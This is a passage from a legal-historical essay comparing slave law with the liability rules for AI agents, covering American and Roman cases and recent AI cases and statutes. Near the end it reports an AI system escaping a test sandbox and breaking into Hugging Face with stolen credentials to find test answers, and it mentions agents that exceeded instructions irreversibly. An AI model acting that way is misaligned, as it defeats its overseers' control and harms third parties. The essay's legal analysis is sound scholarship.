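Both of these explanations start from what slaveholders wanted. Tushnet's 1975 article, *The American Law of Slavery, 1810-1860*, starts instead from how lawyers reason. The first judges to hear slave cases had no earlier ones to follow, so they borrowed from other areas of law. They compared slaves to horses in disputes over sales, and to children or lunatics in other cases. They also classed slaves as real or personal property depending on whether they favoured a dead man's heirs or his creditors. Later judges had enough slave cases to treat slavery as a separate branch of law with its own rules.

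This helps explain why Mississippi's judges sentenced a man to hang for murdering a slave in *State v. Jones* but said nearly forty years later, in *George v. State*, that the common law did not protect slaves. In *Jones* the court asked whether a slave was a human being like those the common law already protected, while in *George* it asked what the statutes on slaves provided.

In a book with the same main title (1981), Tushnet added that Southern judges worked with two sets of ideas. An employer bought only a worker's labour, but a master controlled a slave's whole life. Judges tried to apply law to market dealings in slaves and leave the rest to owners' conscience and affections. Ruffin did this in *State v. Mann* when he refused to punish a battery that he condemned morally. But both sets of ideas applied to a hired slave, since the hirer had paid for his labour in the market and also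 had a master's power over him. Tushnet conceded, in a passage Fede quotes, that "any judge could choose" whichever set of ideas gave the result he wanted, at the risk of seeming inconsistent later. That makes it hard to say what ruling would count against the theory.

In *The Bondsman's Burden*, the economist Jenny Bourne Wahl (1998) draws on thousands of disputes to argue that Southern judges made efficient rules, which protected property and helped to keep slavery profitable. An efficient rule, roughly, puts a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. In an overview she wrote as Bourne, she notes that sellers of slaves had to disclose known defects and often had to pay for unknown ones, while buyers of ordinary goods bought at their own risk. A seller who had lived with a man for years could tell whether the man was ill far more easily than a stranger at an auction could.

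Wahl's theory allows for rulings against individual owners, as long as the rule behind them made slavery work better overall. It also explains some rules that benefited slaves. In the 1850s, several railroads had to pay owners because their engineers had not warned slaves off the tracks, even when the slaves had been careless.

*The Bondsman Burden* (Wahl, 1993), an earlier article on carriers, says in its abstract that Southern law encouraged "parties with legal standing" to act efficiently. Slaves had no standing in these disputes, so their losses did not count. In the earlier railroad example, halving the danger to a hired slave was worth $18, so a precaution that did this for $25 would not be worth buying, no matter how much the man valued his own life.

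### Beyond the published opinions

All of these explanations rely heavily on statutes and appeal court opinions. Johnson (1997), in *Inconsistency, Contradiction, and Complete Confusion*, calls these "unreliable" guides to what happened, because judges wrote as if they had settled questions that people kept disputing in county courts. Lawyers there used whatever language suited their clients. They could cite the same slave's escape as proof that the seller had hidden the slave's bad character or that the buyer had been brutal.

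Johnson also argues that slaves influenced these cases without testifying. In an 1856 Louisiana lawsuit over a slave named Henry, who had escaped after his sale, the auctioneer recalled that Henry "appeared sulky", spoke of his wife in town and refused to go to a buyer from the country. Henry's objection became evidence in a dispute between white people about who should bear the loss.

Gross's *Double Character* studies local civil trials in the Deep South in which buyers sued over slaves they considered physically or morally defective, and owners sued supervisors who had whipped or neglected their slaves. She found that witnesses explained slaves' behaviour differently from the judges who later wrote opinions. A historian who reads only the opinions will miss many of the witnesses' explanations and every dispute that nobody could afford to appeal.

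### Nine outcomes

The table compares the explanations with nine outcomes from appellate rulings and statutes. It therefore tests how well the explanations account for the declared law, which is only part of what Johnson and Gross want historians to study.

| Outcome | Agency recognised? | Who gained | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner owes for business done through slaves (*Gore v. Buzzard*) | Yes | The tanner, and owners in general | Higginbotham and Kopytoff; Wahl |
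| Owner does not pay for a slave's unauthorised trespass (*Parham v. Blackwelder*) | Yes | Owners | Higginbotham and Kopytoff |
| Owner pays without being at fault (Louisiana) | Yes | Victims | Wahl, in part |
| Employer pays when co-workers kill a hired slave (*Scudder v. Woodbridge*) | Yes, but a slave could not safely object | The owner | Wahl |
| Slaves can testify only in slaves' capital trials (Virginia, 1732) | Only there | White defendants | Fede, in part |
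| Slave goes to prison for robbing the mail (*United States v. Amy*) | Yes | The government | Fede |
| Killing an overseer is manslaughter, not murder (*State v. Will*) | Yes | Will and his owner | None fully |
| Slave can sue for freedom | Yes | The claimant | Higginbotham and Kopytoff, with difficulty |
| Slaves cannot choose freedom under a will (*Bailey v. Poindexter's Executor*) | No | The heirs | Tushnet's 1975 article |

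Higginbotham and Kopytoff's explanation works well for the everyday civil cases, but it depends on what they mean by the owner's interest. They count even Gore's defeat as support because it was good for owners in general, but one could say that of almost any ruling against a single owner. And when two owners fought over the price of a dead slave, as in *Wright v. Weatherly*, a judge could not decide which of them should lose just by aiming to protect property.

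Higginbotham and Kopytoff also cite Chief Justice Marshall's remark in *Boyce v. Anderson* about slaves' volition as an example of a court recognising slaves as a special kind of property. In that case, however, this recognition worked against the owner.

Louisiana's strict liability is harder for any theory based on owners' interests to explain, because owners in Mississippi ran similar plantations but usually paid nothing. The obvious difference is Louisiana's Roman and French law. Bourne writes that slave law in practice differed little between civil-law and common-law states, but here the difference could cost an owner the price of a slave.

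Efficiency explains Louisiana's rule better, because holding owners liable gives them a reason to prevent harm. But the other states' rules then need an explanation, especially Judge Bay's rule in *Snee v. Trice*, which excused owners even when field hands were merely careless.

Fede can explain why a Virginia court would use a slave's testimony to convict another slave, but not why it excluded free black witnesses, who had no owner.

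### Could recognition help the slave?

Wedgwood cites *State v. Will* and *State v. Jones* against Fede, who claims that every legal protection for slaves served planters' interests. She thinks he never proves this and is too quick to assume that no Southern judge meant what he wrote. She accepts that slaves could not enforce most legal protections themselves, but says they could still benefit from them, as a married woman could benefit from a lawsuit in her husband's name.

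Her argument about *Will* is stronger, because the owner's money explains only how the case reached Justice Gaston. Gaston based his ruling, which saved Will's life, on Will's terror and anger.

Wedgwood's other example is weaker. In *Waddill v. Martin* (1845), Ruffin approved an executor's payment of $143.97 to a dead man's slaves out of the proceeds of a cotton crop. He said that humanity had first led owners to let slaves earn something from their own plots. But he also said the custom made slaves work harder and save for the master as well as for themselves, so Higginbotham and Kopytoff's account or Wahl's could explain the ruling just as well.

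Slaves had no rights against their owners, but Virginia's courts let them sue for freedom. Higginbotham and Kopytoff argue that this was consistent, because the claimants might already be free and held illegally, and the courts could find out only by letting them sue. Before the hearing, an owner had to promise to let the claimant appear, and put up a bond for the claimant's full value. But when legislators set out a procedure for these suits in 1795, they said they wanted to protect masters from groups that helped slaves sue, and they punished anyone who helped with a suit that failed.

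The judges did not apply this reasoning consistently. In *Peter v. Hargrave* (1848), people freed by their master's will asked for the profits of their labour since his death. They said that the defendants had knowingly kept them in slavery and dragged out the lawsuit on frivolous grounds. Judge Baldwin denied the claim because, until they won, they were slaves "whatever may be their right to freedom". So the court treated them as possibly free when they sued, but as slaves when they asked for the money they had earned.

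Higginbotham and Kopytoff admit that wills like Poindexter's do not fit their pattern. Letting the slaves choose would not have harmed the owner, who was dead and had wanted them to have the choice. In 1799 the same court had let John Pleasants's slaves choose freedom at thirty, and nobody asked whether they had the capacity to choose. Higginbotham and Kopytoff connect the later rulings with growing attacks on slavery. Tushnet's argument that judges came to treat slavery as a closed category also fits the timing, although Taney read a general criminal statute to include Amy only a year after *Bailey*.

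### One legal consequence at a time

Johnson points out that historians have used the word "humanity" for different things, including a slave's ability to act, individual qualities and feelings. Gore's slaves carried messages, the buyer in *Summers* wanted particular people, and Gaston took account of Will's terror. A judge could recognise any one of these without the others, and still had to decide what legal effect to give it.

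The table's second column has no single answer because courts ruled on specific questions, such as whether a slave's message could bind his owner, whether a slave could go to prison for theft, or whether a jury could hear a slave's account of what he had seen. Each question had its own precedents and statutes, so a judge could answer yes to one and no to another without deciding whether a slave was a person.

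Courts could work this way because the law already granted some legal capacities and withheld others for other people, such as children and married women. Tushnet gives an example from Louisiana, whose code classed slaves as immovable property, like land. In 1832 the state's Supreme Court remarked that slaves, being men, could not strictly count as immovables located in any particular parish, but it kept the classification and worked around it. White people who did business involving slaves could also plan for the rules. A tanner could find out whether an owner approved of a deal, and Mary Skipwith could write a ban on blasting into her contract.

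Giving someone legal capacity for some purposes but not others is not unjust in itself. As Higginbotham and Kopytoff observe, courts refused to enforce children's contracts in order to protect the children. When they refused to enforce Sawney's contract, they were protecting Carter, and they did not claim to be acting for Sawney's good. Because most of the disputes that set these rules were between white people, the enslaved person had no chance to argue that a court which punished her for her choices should also let her keep her wages or refuse a man. She was subject to all the rules together, although the owner, the creditor and the prosecutor each needed an answer to only one question.

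## How far can slave law be compared with the law of AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world with little supervision. Suppose a baker uses one to buy supplies, and it orders forty tonnes of flour at twice the market price. The baker did not ask for the flour and had no reason to expect the order. The agent owns nothing, so when the miller asks for his money, somebody has to decide whether the baker must pay. A Roman praetor faced much the same problem when a slave bought grain on credit.

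The comparison is strongest when the law classes the decision-maker as property, the owner profits from delegating decisions but cannot foresee everything the decision-maker will do, and outsiders are reluctant to deal with the decision-maker until they know who is responsible for the results.

### Who made the comparison

The comparison is older than today's AI. In his 1981 article *Frankenstein unbound*, Lehman-Wilzig looked for legal precedents for intelligent machines. According to *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), he discussed slavery alongside product liability, dangerous animals, children and adults with diminished capacity.

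Andrew Katz, a technology lawyer, developed the comparison with Roman law in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008). He considered programs that trade shares or bid in online auctions. If a programming error makes such a program overpay wildly, he asked, can the sellers keep the inflated price, or should they have noticed that it was exceeding its authority? The case of Titianus Primus had raised a similar question about the slave who took on the barley dealers' debts. Katz suggested giving each program a fund modelled on the peculium, which later writers call a digital peculium.

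In *Killers, fridges, and slaves*, Pagallo (2011) extended the comparison to robots. He noted that robots learn from their surroundings, so even their designers cannot fully predict what they will do. He thought the peculium suited robots' contracts. For the harm robots cause, he also considered comparisons with children, pets and employees, but doubted that any single one would be enough. Heine and Quintavalla (online 2023) also did not treat Roman law as a blueprint, but they took from it the lessons that several kinds of claim can exist side by side and that the Romans worked out gradually who should bear which risk.

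These writers, like more recent ones, rely almost entirely on Roman commerce. *Operational Agency* (2026) opens with the peculium, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes it as a cap on what the owner owed. The cap did not apply if the owner had ordered the deal, gained from it or put the slave in charge of the business.

Kaplan (2015) is a rare exception. In *Officer, arrest that robot!*, he imagines a household robot on its way to buy coffee. It sees a man take a woman's purse and wrestles him to the ground, but the man and woman are a married couple arguing over car keys. Neither the robot's owner nor its manufacturer was at fault, so the judge turns to the American slave codes. He orders the robot's memory erased and gives the victim the use of the robot for a year. Kaplan is right that these codes punished slaves for their crimes. But in most Southern states, a man injured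 by a slave would have received nothing from an owner who had not authorised the attack. The judge's order is closer to Roman noxal surrender, or to Louisiana's version of it.

American law may have been neglected partly because historians came to it late. Morris notes that even the leading nineteenth-century studies of slave law left out torts. This neglect matters because the Roman rules on trade, taken alone, make slave law seem like a sensible balance between owners and outsiders. American judges also had to deal with property that made its own decisions, and most of them left the victims without compensation. The resemblance between slaves and AI agents therefore cannot settle who should pay when an agent causes harm.

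### What agents can now do

One of the two reasons Heine and Quintavalla gave for caution was that slaves could do an "infinitely broader" range of things than an AI system could do on its own. The journal accepted their article in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they described an AI that drafts and signs a contract as something for the future.

This reason is out of date. Chesterman writes in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) that electronic agents already conclude trades and negotiate contracts for people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls AI agents the first actors able to do business autonomously without a clear legal status. Hesychus also did business, but everyone knew he was legally a slave.

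Slaves also cooked, harvested and nursed children, which AI agents mostly cannot do. But the legal claims the praetor allowed concerned lending, buying and running a business, and AI agents now come much closer to matching what slaves did in that kind of work. The comparison has therefore become more useful for the commercial questions that interested Katz.

### Persons and programs

Heine and Quintavalla's other reason was that slaves were people who could think and feel. This difference would remain even if AI systems became better at business. Hesychus was a person whom the law wrongly denied standing, whereas people disagree about whether anything can be good or bad for an AI system. Chesterman thinks that machines only simulate suffering and that no system has yet shown evidence of consciousness. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), by two lawyers and a philosopher,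 cites research suggesting that some current systems may have mental states and might be able to suffer.

Deibel argues that one can compare the two bodies of law without claiming that AI is like a human being. This is true for some rules but not for others. Justice Gaston reduced Will's conviction to manslaughter because Will had felt terror and anger, and Virginia let slaves sue for freedom because the person suing might already be free. Both decisions depended on what the enslaved person felt or was entitled to, so one cannot apply their reasoning to a program without first showing that it has feelings or entitlements.

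Most of the commercial rules do not have this problem, because they depended on what the owner had ordered, whom he had put in charge, what he had gained and what an outsider could reasonably know. A customer reading the notice outside a Roman shop did not need to know the manager's state of mind. The rules on livestock did not require a mind either. An owner was liable when his mule kicked a groom, even though the jurists thought animals incapable of wrongdoing.

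### Slaves had no manufacturer

Unlike Stichus, an AI agent has a developer that built and trained it. A separate deployer often puts it to use. The developer may be able to change how the agent behaves long after selling it.

The main excuse that Southern judges made for owners is weaker for developers. Judge Bay said that slaves had wills of their own, and Ruffin called the owner as innocent as the neighbour whose wood the slave had cut. But people determine a robot's goals, even if only by deciding how it will learn, as Bryson (2010) points out in *Robots Should Be Slaves*. Pagallo's point about unpredictability partly answers this, though a developer that cannot predict what its agent will do can still decide whether to sell it.

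The Roman rule that made Seius liable for a theft Stichus had committed under an earlier owner would also work badly for AI agents. If a customer were liable in the same way for an agent that was faulty when it left the developer, the developer would escape liability. Pagallo quotes a similar warning from Asaro that putting all the liability on owners could unfairly protect manufacturers.

Rules that divided responsibility are more useful. In *Gaillardet v. Demaries*, the victim could sue the slave's owner or, for careless work, the hirer. Southern slave sellers often had to pay for defects they had not known about, although the "defect" was a human being's illness or character. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes Kolt's proposal to divide liability among those who design, deploy and use agents, based on how well each could have prevented the harm and whether each can pay for it.

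### Copying and deleting

Noxal surrender limited what an owner paid, but he still lost the value of the slave he gave up. A company that hands over one copy of an AI agent and keeps another loses almost nothing, and the victim receives a copy of the program that harmed him.

Katz wondered whether someone harmed by a robot might receive ownership of it. This could work for a robot with an expensive body. It could also work for software if the company had to give up every copy and all its rights. But the rights to a popular agent might be worth millions, in which case the company would pay the damages instead.

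Deletion causes a similar problem. At Rome, an owner usually owed nothing if the slave died before the case formally began. An owner who killed a slave to escape a claim would have lost the slave's price and faced punishment, but an owner can delete a program at no cost and reinstall it the next day.

It may also be hard to say which agent caused the harm. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* asks whether a retrained model is still the same one, and whose obligations survive when a company merges two models. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns that an agent under sanctions could clone itself and obtain new credentials. It compares this to a "phoenix company", which closes to escape its liabilities and starts again under another name.

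Rules that attach to a business are therefore easier to apply to AI agents than rules that attach to a particular slave. A Roman who put a slave in charge of a shop had to honour the shop's contracts, and he would also have been bound by those of any manager who replaced the slave. Similarly, the baker could be liable for orders placed on the bakery's account, whichever copy of the agent placed them. The miller would still need to know whose agent he was dealing with. Katz noted that a person's status was public knowledge in Rome but is easy to hide online, so he proposed a register that would let outsiders check who owned an agent.

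### Threats and rewards

Roman masters encouraged slaves to work hard by letting them save for their freedom, and owners everywhere used the whip. Katz doubted that anyone could punish, reward or free a program in the foreseeable future. Kaplan thinks punishment could work if it interferes with a program's goals, because a program that pursues goals rationally will change its behaviour when it meets an obstacle. He adds that it might even learn from seeing copies of itself held to account.

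Kaplan may be right about some systems, but a court could not assume it. Retraining an agent is the more direct way to change it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* notes that developers already have methods for turning corrections into changes in a model. Retraining is closer to repair than to deterrence, and it happens only if a developer chooses to do it.

This undermines Ruffin's argument in the stolen wood case that criminal punishment would deter trespasses without making owners pay. If punishment does not deter an agent, courts have to put pressure on the people who can supervise or retrain it. The Pharisees' fear of the angry slave also applies much less, because an agent without grievances has no reason to run up debts for its owner out of spite. An outsider might still trick it into running up those debts.

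### "Robots Should Be Slaves"

Bryson, an AI researcher, argued that people should build, sell and legally classify robots as slaves. She chose the word deliberately, and used it to mean "servants you own", not people you own. She thought that treating robots as persons would harm real people, because they would spend time and money on machines, and companies could blame machines for decisions the companies had made. She also said manufacturers had a duty to make robots to which nobody could have obligations. A robot's memory should be backed up and its body should be easy to replace, so that nobody would hesitate to save a human being from a fire instead of the robot.

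Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, agreed with Bryson that human welfare should come first and that robots should not have rights, but they objected to calling robots slaves. They argued that only a being that can be dehumanised can be a slave, so anyone who calls a robot a slave has already humanised it. They compared the robot's owner to the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who believed they were giving a stranger painful electric shocks. The stranger was an unharmed actor, but some volunteers felt like murderers. In the same way, a person who treats a robot as a slave becomes a kind of slave owner, even if the robot suffers nothing.

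Bryson later gave up the phrase. In *clones should not be slaves* (2015), she explained that she had assumed humans cannot be slaves, so she had thought the phrase stressed that robots are not human. She had since realised that nobody can use the word "without invoking its human history". In the podcast episode *The Robot Uprising*, she told Molinsky that she regretted the original title, which she had chosen after her earlier papers on the subject attracted little notice. She still held that people should not own beings with moral claims and so should not manufacture them.

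### Does the comparison demean enslaved people?

Scholars of race and technology have objections that go beyond one title. *Beyond the Command* (2021) argues that designing machines to be subservient recreates relations between master and slave and "passes them off as legitimate". *Surrogate Humanity* (Atanasoski and Vora, 2019) describes robots and AI as stand-ins for human workers in an economy shaped by racism. Chude-Sokei, in *Les machines et l’éthique de la miscégénation*, writes that such metaphors hide the history they depend on while keeping its emotional force. His essay reproduces a picture of "Rastus", a 1931 robot presented as a "mechanical Negro".

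Some evidence suggests that people bring racial attitudes to machines. *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities* (Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues, 2018) analysed 535 comments on videos of three robots that looked like women. Commenters dehumanised the robots with Black and Asian features more often than the one with white features. The study did not test literature professor Gregory Hampton's suggestion to Molinsky that treating machines as slaves makes people treat each other worse.

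Chesterman calls the analogy between freeing slaves and recognising machines "powerful but perilous", because equating AI with oppressed people could trivialise the achievement of human rights. He also says that long-discarded slave laws are "not the strongest case" for an AI version of the peculium, since a legislature could create such a fund today without Roman precedent.

He is right that slave law has no authority over the question. Its rules can still be evidence of what happens when owners profit from decisions they do not make, as long as the people those rules harmed are included. An account that covers only the peculium leaves out Celia and the slaves whom Roman judges tortured for testimony. Pagallo and Deibel both say they are not recommending slavery as a model, but a reader who learns only about slaves as business managers could easily think slavery was milder than it was.

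### Could the law repeat the mistake?

The opposite worry is that an AI system might one day have interests while the law still classes it as property. Chesterman accepts that refusing to recognise a conscious machine "might echo past exclusions". *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* warns that classing advanced AI as objects could reopen the legal dispute over slavery. It also argues that the mixed status of slaves weakened the legal systems of Rome and America by making them incoherent. But courts worked with that mixed status for centuries by deciding one question at a time, and the harm it did to enslaved people was a greater problem than the incoherence.

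Molinsky told Hampton that some roboticists see nothing wrong with robot servants because they think robots will never be conscious. Hampton replied that defenders of slavery had similarly argued that slaves were not human or intelligent. This resemblance does not show that the roboticists are wrong. Ignorance was also not the main problem in the courts. Judge Walker of Alabama wrote that slaves had "intellect, conscience, and will" in the same opinion that denied them the power to choose freedom. Evidence that an AI system has interests might therefore not stop people from treating it as property, especially if they had already paid for it.

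Bryson's solution is to avoid building machines that have interests. Developers would have to know which designs give a machine interests, and researchers do not yet agree on whether any existing system has them.

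## Who is liable today when an AI agent causes harm?

If an AI agent orders forty tonnes of flour that nobody wanted, the miller cannot sue the agent, but has to sue the developer, the deployer or the user who gave the agent its task. *Operational Agency* explains that American law treats an AI system as property, so the system has no rights and owes no duties. Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) also passed statutes forbidding the grant of personhood to AI.

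### Orders and promises

Around 2000, American legislators established that a program can make a binding contract for the person using it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law of 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without anyone reviewing what it does. Two such programs can make a contract even if nobody at either company knows about it. The Act treats the program as a tool, so its dealings are those of the person using it. Under a federal statute of 2000, a person cannot escape a contract merely because a program made it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to that person.

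The baker would therefore start off owing the price. He could still argue that the order was a mistake and that the miller must have noticed. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a similar argument in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, programs made trades at about 250 times the market price, to B2C2's benefit, and Quoine reversed them. The judges asked what B2C2's programmer had known, because programs have no knowledge of their own. Most of them thought he had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake, and held that Quoine had no right to cancel the trades. Programmers usually write their software long before any particular trade, so this test makes it hard to prove that they knew of a mistake. A miller who read the baker's order himself would be in a weaker position than B2C2, because he knows what flour costs.

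A company may also have to pay for what its software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which *Law at the Speed of AI* cites on deployers' responsibility, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow this, and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It based its decision on the airline's carelessness about what the chatbot told people, and did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract. The ruling does not bind other courts and offers little guidance on agents that bargain.

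### Why software is not an "agent" in law

Engineers call these programs agents, but in law the word refers to one party in a relationship between persons. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents (quoted in Kolt 2025, *Governing AI Agents*). A program is not a legal person and has no legal power to consent, so most scholars class it as an instrument of whoever uses it. Some scholars, including Samir Chopra and Laurence White, have still argued for applying agency law to contracts made by programs.

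The classification affects how many people a victim can sue. A person injured by a human agent can usually sue the agent, and often the employer too. If a human agent makes a deal without authority, the other party can often recover from the agent for having claimed that authority. An AI agent cannot be sued in either case. Vicarious liability is also hard to apply, because it depends on a wrong by the employee, and a program cannot legally commit one. A judge could apply the employer's rule by analogy anyway. But Southern judges did that with slaves, and people whom slaves had deliberately harmed were left with nobody to sue.

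Kolt, a law professor, still finds agency law useful for identifying what can go wrong. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The example raises questions lawyers have long asked about human agents with loose instructions, such as what the user authorised, what the agent has to report, when it must ask for consent, and whether it may pass work on to other agents. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and legal enforcement, will work on systems that very quickly make decisions nobody can interpret. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and to assign liability. The questions from agency law could also help a judge decide whether a user was careless, for example by handing over $100,000 without setting any limits.

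### Reasonable care

Most claims for harm outside a contract depend on negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, an analysis of a bill on AI, begins with the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by managing their property without ordinary care. This rule covers AI agents because they are property.

Suppose a farm uses an AI agent to run its irrigation pumps, and each year the agent has a 1 per cent chance of flooding a neighbour's house and doing $40,000 of damage. The expected harm is $400 a year. If the farm could prevent the flood by paying someone $300 a year to check the pumping schedule, a court would probably think it careless not to, and the farm would have to pay for the damage. If the checks cost $600 a year, the farm could reasonably skip them, and the neighbour would bear the $40,000 loss.

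*Operational Agency* argues that an agent's autonomy protects the people behind it even more than this. In its main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The copyright owner cannot sue any of the agents. The user gave a lawful, general instruction and knew nothing about the copying, and the developer can point out that its program has many lawful uses.

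*Law at the Speed of AI* gives a partial answer based on what a deployer could foresee. To be liable for negligence, a defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, but not exactly how it would happen. Companies have already published reports of agents that exceeded their instructions and did things nobody could undo, so a deployer can hardly call the next such incident unforeseeable. This argument is convincing for the flooded house but helps the copyright owner much less, because, according to *Operational Agency*, she has to prove that someone deliberately copied her work or knew about the copying.

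Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Judge Bay had accepted an equivalent argument about slaves in *Snee v. Trice*, where he excused slave owners partly because slaves had wills of their own. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, while the state's labour federation supported it.

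The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow. AB 316 removes a defence without giving victims a new claim, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or show that somebody else was partly to blame. The farm could argue that $600 was too much to spend, and a copyright owner would still have to prove knowledge.

Connecticut has a similar rule for employers. Since 1 October 2026, the state's SB 5 has barred them from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

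### Defective products

Under product liability law, a victim can often recover damages without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but must prove that the product was defective. In the United States, it is uncertain whether software counts as a product, because the standard summary of the law mainly covers tangible goods. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims over a chatbot app but did not decide whether the app was defective.

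The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets rules on liability for defective products. It replaces a 1985 directive and extends the word "product" to software, as a European Parliament summary confirms. The original text applied to products marketed after 9 December 2026, but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December", so the new rules also cover a system that first goes on sale on the 9th. The old rules will continue to apply to products already on the market unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new directive, as Product Law Perspective (2026) explains. Developers update AI systems often, so a lot will depend on which updates courts consider substantial.

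The new rules make it harder for developers to avoid liability. Developers cannot exclude liability by contract, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and a failure to provide security updates can make a product defective. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, which weakens the excuse that an agent changed after its release. The victim still has to prove the defect and its connection to the harm, but a court will presume either one if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

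The directive only compensates human beings, so the miller's company could not use it to recover the price of the flour. The owner of the flooded house could use it against the developer of a defective irrigation agent, but not against the farm, which only used the agent. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue users like the farm by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's carelessness had caused what an AI system did.

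The European Commission dropped that proposal in 2025. Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) concludes that product liability is now the main recourse for consumers harmed by AI systems. A victim who wants to sue a careless deployer must rely on ordinary national negligence law.

### Mobley's hundred applications

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through hiring software made by Workday and was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. Workday replied that it sold software and was not an employer.

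In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let most of the case go ahead. Federal discrimination statutes count an employer's "agent" as an employer, and Mobley alleged that employers had given Workday the job of rejecting candidates. The ruling does not conflict with the scholars' view, because the agent here is Workday, a company that Mobley can sue, not its software.

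Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who unknowingly used the tool would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor were not their agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin also wrote that treating software decisions differently from human ones "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws". She dismissed Mobley's own claim of intentional discrimination but let him argue that Workday's tools had a disproportionate effect on people like him.

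In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under that law Workday is responsible for its own part in the hiring process, whether or not its customers are liable. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

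The parties are now disputing how many people can sue together. More than 15,000 have joined the age discrimination claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. She will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes a statement from Workday that its technology looks only at qualifications.

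Workday's best argument may be that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000 applicants, a claim summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). By Workday's count, the applicants had dealt with 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, and they described the same rejections or silence from both. An applicant cannot tell from a rejection email whether the employer had switched on a disputed feature. The neighbour whose barn burned down had a similar problem of proof when the only witness to the owner's order was a slave who could not testify against the owner.

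### An attack nobody ordered

In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the system used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face concluded that the system was looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

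California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance (an interference with rights that the whole community shares). According to his complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted two and a half days. He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards.

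Bonta is suing over what OpenAI itself knew and failed to prevent, so he does not have to show that the agents' acts were legally OpenAI's. A Roman could sue a slave's owner on similar grounds if the owner had known of the slave's wrong and could have stopped it. If Bonta proves that OpenAI ignored earlier losses of control, those incidents will matter much as a dog's earlier bites do in a case against its owner. He is asking for court orders, penalties of $2,500 per violation, restitution and OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations, but not for damages for Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

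### The nearest slave-law rules

| Modern rule | Nearest rule for slaves | Who may still go unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| A program's contracts bind its user | A Roman owner owed the debts of a manager he had appointed | A seller who must have noticed the mistake |
| Negligence | A Roman owner paid in full if he knew and could have prevented the wrong | The victim of a careful deployer |
| AB 316 | None; it rejects Bay's argument in *Snee v. Trice* | The same victim |
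| EU product liability | Sellers often paid for defects they had not known about | Businesses, and people harmed by an agent that was not defective |
| Workday can be liable as its customers' agent | A Louisiana victim could sue the owner or, for careless work, the hirer | Applicants who cannot prove that the software scored them |

Some of these parallels are only approximate. A deployer can be negligent if it should have known of a risk, while the Roman rule required actual knowledge. Slave sellers were liable only to the buyer, but the EU's directive also protects people who never bought the product.

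Modern rules don't let a deployer hand over its AI agent instead of paying damages, as noxal surrender let a Roman slave owner do. A deployer usually owes nothing unless it was careless, in which case it owes the full damages even if its agent is worth less. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats strict liability for deployers as an open question and warns that it could discourage companies from using agents unless they have a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

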